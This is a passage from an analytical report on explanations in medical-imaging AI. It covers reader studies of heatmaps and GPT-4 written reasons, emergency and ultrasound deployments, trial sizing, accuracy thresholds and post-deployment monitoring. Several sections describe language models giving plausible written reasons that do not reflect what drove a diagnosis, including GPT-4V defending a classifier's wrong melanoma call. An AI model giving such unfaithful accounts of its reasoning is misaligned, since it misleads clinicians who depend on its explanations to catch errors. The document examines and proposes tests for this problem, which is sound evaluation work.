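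Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. That display did rank first, but the differences between the displays were not statistically significant, and there were only about 19 physicians for each combination of display and order. The results give no reason to think that any explanation made physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did, and they do not prove that explanations made them less accurate.

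Physicians' confidence rose by 2.8 points with the Grad-CAM heatmap (p = 0.019) and by 1.8 points with the prediction alone (p = 0.131). The difference between the two rises was far from significant (p = 0.569), so these results do not show that heatmaps add confidence without accuracy. Written reasons raised confidence by 3.5 points, which was also not significantly more than the prediction alone.

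Xu and colleagues claim that physicians resisted wrong advice, and describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points with any display. But their unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, so wrong advice could not have lowered it much.

The AI was wrong on an average of 2.5 images per physician. If the groups were equal in size, the 19 human-first physicians with each display made about 48 unaided diagnoses of such images. If physicians were also right 11.5% of the time on these images, five or six of those diagnoses were right. Written reasons lowered lay people's accuracy by 21.1 points from a starting level of about 70%, a loss of roughly 30% of their right answers. If physicians were as easily misled, they would have lost fewer than two right answers, too few for the study to detect.

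Accuracy also doesn't capture most cases in which a physician follows wrong advice. Suppose the patient has Lyme disease, the physician first suspects psoriasis, and the AI suggests eczema. If the physician switches to eczema, accuracy doesn't change, because both diagnoses are wrong. In the lay task, there are only two possible answers, so a person who disagrees with a wrong AI is right, and switching to the AI's answer always lowers accuracy.

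The physicians were also cautious when the AI was right. They could have reached about 79% accuracy by copying its answers, but even with its help their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time. The right diagnosis was among their three about 60% of the time, which suggests that they often put the AI's answer second or third. Giving an AI's suggestions less weight limits the damage when they are wrong, but it isn't the same as recognising which ones are wrong.

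Comparing physicians with the 320 medical students, who did the same task, is fairer than comparing them with lay people. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only on images where the AI was right. After adjustment for experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). But this measure doesn't separate following the AI from not knowing the answer. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both of two images where the AI was wrong 78% of the time (0.885²), and would then count as deferential if they got any other image right. Students may know less dermatology, which would raise their share even if they trusted the AI no more than physicians did.

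For the same reason, it is not surprising that deferential participants had done worse without the AI's help. Participants were labeled deferential unless they correctly diagnosed at least one case the AI got wrong, which better diagnosticians do more often.

One result does favour written reasons for physicians. Confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy among physicians who saw them (0.494) than among physicians without AI (0.084). This held even when the AI was wrong. Judging by the reported p-value, however, the higher correlation comes from only about 26 physicians.

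The AI also looked better in the experiment than it would in practice. Its balanced accuracy on the four main diseases (the average of its accuracy on each disease) was only 47.8%, but the researchers chose images on which it did much better. If physicians used it on ordinary patients, they would benefit less from its correct advice and receive more incorrect advice.

### Seeing the AI first

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw the AI's written reasons first. In the preprint, the share of deferential physicians shown written reasons was 19 points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. However, the difference between the two orders was not significant for physicians, and neither was the average increase of 8.4 points among lay people.

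Final accuracy was almost identical in the two orders for both lay people and physicians. Like the Milan mammography study, this one gives little reason to expect that an unaided first answer would prevent many errors.

### Language-model reasons for radiologists

The wording and layout of written reasons may matter as much as whether the software provides them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, with CT or MRI images and a short description of the patient, and typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

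- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- the five most likely diagnoses, with brief arguments for and against
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons

The last column of the table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong. Where there are two figures, the lower one is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and the higher one is for cases where it was also wrong.

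| Advice | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses with arguments | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasons was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw these reasons also did 7.2 points better than those who saw little or no explanation (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors.

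The last column does not support that conclusion, because radiologists with step-by-step reasons matched a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Their advantage may simply come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, so these radiologists saw 16 correct diagnoses out of 20, while the others saw 15 or 13.

The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasons. But when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. Radiologists scored 89.6% on these cases with little or no explanation, 95.8% with five diagnoses and 94.0% with step-by-step reasons. The researchers point out that this analysis leaves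 out the cases where the advice could make the most difference. In another analysis, which adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, step-by-step reasons no longer had a significant advantage over the other two formats.

The result for lists of five diagnoses is more worrying, because when GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists matched it in most cases. In one published example, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and tumours elsewhere in her body. She had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. GPT-4 gave sensible reasons for ranking its five diagnoses, but melanoma was not among them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five creates an illusion of completeness, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. However, GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, and some wrong answers may have been tempting even without AI. Since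 the radiologists didn't give an answer before seeing the advice, the study can't show how many changed their minds.

The experiment also differs from work in a reading room. In the published example, the description already mentioned the masses in the eye and liver, so the task was to interpret findings rather than detect them. No group saw a heatmap, so the study cannot show whether written reasons are better than heatmaps. The radiologists rated all the kinds of advice as about equally helpful, despite the differences in their accuracy.

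### Whether written reasons describe the model

Written explanations seem to be about the patient, so it is easy to forget that they can misdescribe the model. In the skin study, the researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain that diagnosis, including when the diagnosis was wrong. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so any match between its explanation and what the classifier had used would be a coincidence.

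In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by writing, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, and the mole may well have been asymmetrical, so a reader who checked the photograph could have found the statement true. Xu and colleagues say that GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. They also accept that their instructions may have made it sound more confident. The instructions asked only for short reasons that it was certain of, which left little room for evidence against the diagnosis.

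A language model that makes the diagnosis itself, as GPT-4 did for the radiologists, could in principle give its real reasons, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision. They say unfaithful explanations are of little help in verifying the model's reasoning. In their own experiment they graded the explanations as correct or incorrect, but a medically correct explanation can still leave out what the model relied on. So can step-by-step reasons, because the model produces them as text that need not record the computation that determined the diagnosis.

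A hospital can test this in much the same way as it tests a heatmap, by changing the input:

1. Remove a sign that the model gave as a reason, for instance by editing an irregular border to look smooth, and ask for the diagnosis again. If the diagnosis rarely changes, the sign probably mattered less than the text suggested, although the model may have had other evidence.
2. Add something that should not decide the diagnosis, such as a note that the referring doctor suspects melanoma. If the diagnosis changes but the new reasons don't mention the note, they have left out what changed it.
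3. If a separate language model writes the reasons, give it the opposite diagnosis for the same image. If it defends both equally well, its reasons can't help anyone choose between them.

Suppose that adding a note of the doctor's suspicion changes the model's diagnosis on 40 of 200 images, and the written reasons mention the note on only four of those 40. On the other 36, a clinician who read the reasons carefully would see a list of skin features and could not tell that the note had changed the diagnosis. A heatmap over the photograph would not show this either, because the influence came from the text.

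### Whether examples and concepts are better than heatmaps

The reported advantage of similar cases and named concepts over heatmaps is not established. The skin study provides the most direct evidence on similar cases. Lay people gained 1.4 points more with them than with Grad-CAM when the AI was right and lost 1.7 points more when it was wrong. Physicians' gains with the two displays were within a point of each other. In the earlier chest X-ray experiment, physicians did worse with a typical example than with a box on the film when the advice was right, and about equally badly when it was wrong. Clinicians may still want similar cases for difficult diagnoses, as some in Toronto did, but nobody has shown that similar cases make a wrong prediction easier to recognise.

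Xu and colleagues suggest that similar images are safer for the public than written reasons, because people have to compare the images actively. The loss after wrong advice was smaller with similar images (17.0 points against 21.1), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.389), and the prediction alone did less harm than either. Their display showed only images with the predicted diagnosis. Including close matches with other diagnoses might work better, because it would give users a reason to doubt a wrong prediction.

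Named concepts have somewhat better support, mainly from the German-led group's melanoma research. But its first study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, and its second, by Chanda and colleagues, both compared explanations with no explanation, so neither shows that naming a sign is better than marking its location with a heatmap. The explanations also outlined the relevant region, so dermatologists may have benefited from the outline, the name or both.

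*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that radiologists found attribution maps of prostate lesions difficult to interpret. Concept-based explanations, which name signs of abnormality, seem likely to do better on prostate MRI, because an attribution map can highlight part of the gland without identifying what looks abnormal about it. However, poor ratings of attribution maps are not evidence that concepts work better. Favourable ratings of concepts from a study with different radiologists, a different AI and different scans would not be enough either, since a more accurate AI or clearer lesions could raise the ratings of any explanation. The same radiologists would have to read comparable scans with both kinds of explanation, including scans on which the AI is wrong.

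## Trying the explanation in the clinic and deciding whether to keep it

Clinicians in a busy emergency department may ignore a heatmap, or use it differently than they would in a reader study, where no patient is waiting. Few researchers have checked. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts only four of its 51 studies as prospective clinical deployments, meaning that clinicians used the explanations during real or nearly real patient encounters. The true number may be lower, because in one of the four the clinicians rated still images.

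### Coloured maps in two emergency departments

In March 2020, a university health system in San Diego added coloured maps to chest X-rays in its two emergency departments to help physicians spot COVID-19 pneumonia. Each map appeared alongside the ordinary film after about four minutes. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) reports that 45 physicians answered three short questions about the maps over one month, giving 202 responses.

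In 41 of the 202 responses (20%), the physician said the map had contributed to a decision. Physicians could choose more than one decision, and they chose the treatment plan in 12 responses, further tests in 11, how long the patient stayed in the department in 11, the final diagnosis in six and whether to admit the patient in four. Residents reported an influence more often than senior physicians (26% vs. 17%). Several physicians said they had ordered COVID-19 tests because of the AI, and that some of these tests came back positive in patients they might otherwise have missed.

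The 2026 review says that physicians in this study saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnostic decisions, but the original paper supports neither claim. The developers had trained the model to estimate the probability of consolidation at each pixel, so the colours were its prediction, not a post-hoc explanation. Nobody recorded what the physicians would have decided without the map, so the study can't show that their decisions stayed the same.

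It can't show that they improved either. The 20% is the physicians' own estimate, they were free to decline the survey, and there was no comparison group. In earlier tests the model had wrongly flagged about 27% of films without pneumonia, so false alarms may have prompted some of the extra tests. The study also can't show what a heatmap adds to a score, because the map was the only AI output on the screen. Carlile and colleagues chose a map instead of a number so that physicians would interpret it together with the rest of the clinical picture.

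### Fetal scans and carotid arteries

Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, tested a model that classifies fetal ultrasound images by whether they are good enough to measure. The model outlines the anatomy, scores properties such as symmetry and magnification, and uses those scores to classify each image, so its explanations are named concepts rather than heatmaps. Two experts checked 120 images and agreed with the model's outlines in 83.3% of cases and with its explanations in 74.2%.

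Then 46 clinicians working at six hospitals each looked at 12 still images, and they called the explanations useful in 75.0% of their ratings. The scans came from two hospitals, and none of the clinicians saw the explanations while scanning a patient. The main results also don't show whether the clinicians found correct explanations more useful than incorrect ones.

Trainees called the explanations useful in 66.7% of ratings, compared with 80.1% for experts, although trainees presumably have the most to learn from feedback. Clinicians also tended to find the feedback less useful when the image was poor, which is when an operator most needs it. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model improved scans or clinical outcomes.

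Live use can reveal problems that are not apparent in still images. Wong, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting*, ran a similar model in real-time sessions with novices and experts. The users saw potential benefits, but their feedback also showed a need for help with navigation. A clinician rating a still image would not notice this because they don't have to move the probe. Another problem in ultrasound is that a heatmap that looks anatomically plausible on one stored frame may change on the next ones, as the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* points out.

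The most favourable prospective result comes from Liu and colleagues (2025), whose system grades narrowing of the carotid artery from ultrasound videos. According to the 2026 review, diagnosis improved significantly across three centres, but the review does not report how much of the improvement came from the explanations rather than the AI's grade.

### What a hospital's own trial can find out

The review's search ran to November 2025. It reports that measurements of patient outcomes were notably absent and that no study followed clinicians over time. Nobody therefore knows whether, over several months, clinicians learn when to trust an explanation, stop looking at it, or become worse at reading films without it.

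Randomised trials of medical AI in the clinic are feasible. AuntMinnie's *AI speeds up fetal ultrasound scan times* describes one in which 58 sonographers scanned 78 pregnant women with and without AI. The researchers measured diagnostic performance, scan time and the sonographers' mental effort.

A hospital that wants to test an explanation in this way should first run the software on real films with nobody seeing the output. This shows how often the AI is wrong on local patients and what its heatmaps look like in those cases, without risk to anyone. The hospital can then randomly assign films to appear with the score alone or with the score and the heatmap.

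Such a trial can measure reading time quite quickly, but errors are a different matter. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of films, and radiologists overrule 60% of its wrong outputs with the score alone and 48% with the heatmap. In a trial of 2,000 films there will be about 100 wrong outputs, 50 in each arm. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 50) = 0.099

or 9.9 percentage points, so a real fall of 12 points could easily pass for chance. Reducing the standard error to 4 points takes about 306 wrong outputs per arm, or more than 12,000 films, and more still because each radiologist reads many of them. A hospital therefore needs a reader study with plenty of AI errors before the trial. The trial can then check that nothing unexpected happens in normal work.

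### Checklists for planning and judging a trial

Three published checklists cover many of these points. DECIDE-AI (2022) is a reporting guideline for early, small-scale clinical studies of AI decision support. Researchers who follow it describe the users and the setting, how the AI fitted into the workflow, how often users agreed with the AI, what errors and harms occurred, and how easily people learned to use the system. The guideline covers the whole system, not explanations in particular.

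The guidelines that Jin, Li and colleagues published in 2023 for explanations of medical images have five criteria. An explanation should be understandable to clinicians, relevant to their work, truthful (meaning faithful to the model) and quick enough to compute. The fifth criterion, "informative plausibility", is the hardest to meet. It requires that how plausible an explanation looks should help the clinician judge whether the AI is right. A heatmap fails this criterion if it looks as convincing over a skin fold as it does over a collapsed lung.

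CLIX-M (2025) is a 14-item checklist, with suggested measures, for evaluating explanations in clinical decision support. Its items cover the explanation's purpose and its clinical, decision and model attributes. For ultrasound, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable AI for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) also recommends that developers report how uncertain the explanation itself is and that the system pass uncertain cases to a person.

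A committee can use these lists to find gaps in a vendor's file. The lists don't define how much benefit is enough or how much harm is too much, so the committee has to decide that by weighing the gain from right advice against the loss from wrong advice.

### When an explanation pays

Let p be the share of cases on which the AI is right, g the gain in users' accuracy on those cases, and l the loss on the others. Then

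expected gain = p × g − (1 − p) × l

For lay people in the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, g was 8.6 percentage points and l was 14.6 with the AI's prediction alone. With written reasons, g rose to 13.4 and l to 21.1. The AI was right on ten of the 12 images, so the formula gives written reasons a gain of 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 = 7.65 points, which matches the 7.7 that the researchers measured.

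Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons raise users' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI is right and lower it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. If p is the AI's accuracy, the two effects cancel when p × 4.8 = (1 − p) × 6.5, so p = 6.5 / 11.3 = 57.5%. Above that accuracy, users do better with written reasons than with the prediction alone. The table applies the same formula to other levels of AI accuracy and gives the change in users' accuracy in percentage points.

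| AI right on | Prediction alone | With Grad-CAM heatmap | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of cases | −1.8 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 75% | +2.8 | +3.3 | +4.8 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +8.3 | +11.7 |

The 58% threshold is easy to misuse. When the AI is right on 60% of cases, written reasons are slightly better than the prediction alone, but both are worse than having no AI. The AI must be right on more than 61% of cases for written reasons to beat unaided judgement, and on more than 63% for the prediction alone to do so. A committee should always include "no AI" in the comparison.

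The threshold is also sensitive to errors in the 4.8 and the 6.5. It would be 73% if the true extra gain were half as large, and 40% if the true extra loss were half as large.

The sum assumes that a missed melanoma and a false alarm are equally bad. It also assumes that results from lay people who had only two answers to choose from will hold for whoever uses the product. Finally, it assumes that g and l stay the same when the AI's accuracy or the mix of cases changes, which is often wrong.

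The last assumption matters most when a hospital uses a reader study with unusually hard films. In the invented study, a heatmap raised the share of mistakes that readers corrected from 50% to 75%, but lowered the share of right answers that they kept from 75% to 60%. Readers were initially wrong on 80 of the 280 films that the AI got right, and initially right on 80 of the 120 that it got wrong. Suppose a hospital reads 1,000 films and the AI is right on 950.

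| Radiologists' first answer, where the AI is right | Extra mistakes corrected with the heatmap | Extra right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 29% of films, as in the study | 950 × 0.286 × 0.25 = 68 | 50 × 0.667 × 0.15 = 5 |
| Wrong on 2% of films | 950 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 5 | 50 × 0.667 × 0.15 = 5 |

The heatmap looks excellent in the first row and useless in the second, although radiologists respond to it the same way in both. If most ordinary films are easy, the AI has few mistakes to correct. The hospital needs to know how often its own radiologists disagree with the AI, which it can learn from the silent run.

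For real clinicians, the gains and losses from an explanation may nearly cancel out, as they did for the neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours. Small drawbacks, such as extra reading time, can then decide whether to keep the explanation. Readers in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues took 3.6 seconds longer per film with a heatmap. Over 20,000 films a year, that adds up to 20 hours of a radiologist's time.

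### When a missed cancer costs more

A false alarm for melanoma usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed melanoma can kill. Evaluators can allow for this by counting each missed cancer as w false alarms. If a share m of the affected answers concerns missed cancers, each percentage point counts, on average, as 1 + m × (w − 1) percentage points of false alarms.

The share may differ between the mistakes an explanation corrects and those it causes. Xu and colleagues do not report it separately for right and wrong advice, so the shares in the next table are assumptions. The table shows how accurate the AI must be before written reasons beat the prediction alone.

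| Missed cancers among extra mistakes corrected / caused | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 10 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 10% / 50% | 58% | 74% | 80% | 83% |
| 50% / 10% | 58% | 39% | 32% | 27% |

For the second row with w = 10, the extra gain is worth 4.8 × 1.9 = 9.1 and the extra loss 6.5 × 5.5 = 35.8, so the threshold is 35.8 / (9.1 + 35.8) = 80%.

The weight w makes no difference if missed cancers make up the same share of the mistakes the explanation corrects and the mistakes it causes. It matters when the explanation mostly prevents false alarms but sometimes leads people to dismiss a cancer they had found. This may have happened with the lay participants, because they improved mainly on harmless moles and hardly at all on melanomas. With w = 20, the threshold is 83%, which equals the AI's accuracy in the experiment, and written reasons no longer have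 any advantage.

The low thresholds in the last row don't justify using a poor AI, because they compare written reasons only with showing the prediction by itself. A committee should agree on w, ideally with clinicians and patients, before it sees the results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the weight that favours a product everyone likes.

### Show it, keep it for auditors, or leave it out

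| Decision | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Show it to clinicians | A reader study with the model's own errors, in which the intended users decide better with the explanation than with the score alone. The weighted sum is positive at the hospital's own AI accuracy and case mix. A local trial finds no rise in accepted errors. |
| Keep it for auditors | On this product, the explanation passes the deletion and randomisation tests and reveals shortcuts that testers planted. Nobody has shown that it improves clinicians' decisions. |
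| Leave it out | The explanation fails those tests, or the vendor will not allow them, and it has no proven benefit to users. |

The evidence needed also depends on the explanation's purpose. A hospital can keep a mark that only shows radiologists where to look, even if it fails the randomisation test, provided a reader study finds that it helps. The hospital should then label the mark as a location, not as the AI's reasoning. In the United States, however, triage software is not allowed to mark locations.

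If the evidence is missing, the safer default is to leave the explanation off the clinical screen. Little is lost, since clinicians still see the score and auditors can still compute the maps. Showing an untested explanation may do more harm, because staff get used to it and the hospital loses the chance to compare their decisions with and without it.

The decision should name the users and the software version it covers. A hospital might reasonably show outlines to emergency doctors who read films alone at night, but not to the chest radiologists who read them the next morning. The hospital should decide again when the vendor replaces the model, even if the new model is more accurate.

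### What to monitor afterwards

The best way to keep checking whether the explanation helps is to hide it on a random tenth of films. If clinicians do just as well on those films, the explanation is not helping. Staff should know that some explanations are hidden, so that nobody mistakes a missing one for a negative result.

The hospital also needs to know which AI outputs were wrong. Radiologists will discover many false alarms as they work, but a film that both they and the AI called normal rarely gets a second look. The hospital should therefore regularly check a random sample of negative films against later scans or an independent reading to find missed abnormalities, which are the errors that matter most.

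The hospital can use these results to track how often clinicians overrule wrong outputs. Suppose they overruled 60% of false alarms in the reader study, but only 16 of 40 (40%) in the latest quarter. If the true rate were still 60%, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or 7.7 points, so a 20-point drop is unlikely to be chance. Staff may have started to trust the heatmap's patches too much, or the AI's false alarms may have become more convincing, for instance after a change of scanner. The hospital should compare overrule rates on films read with and without the heatmap to find out whether it is involved.

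A fixed set of about 100 films helps detect changes in the software. After every update, a technician runs the software on them again, compares the scores and heatmaps with the stored ones, and repeats the deletion test. For ultrasound, the set should contain short video clips so the technician can see whether the heatmap jumps between neighbouring frames while the score stays the same.

Loss of skill takes longer to show. Once or twice a year, clinicians can read a new set of films of similar difficulty without AI. If their accuracy falls, the hospital can schedule regular reading without AI. It should not blame the heatmap alone, because the AI's score may also weaken their skills.

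The committee should write down in advance what would make it switch the explanation off. For the pneumothorax software, it might switch off the heatmap if radiologists overrule fewer wrong outputs with it than without it for two quarters in a row, or if an update fails the deletion test. The contract should let the hospital switch off the heatmap and keep using the AI.
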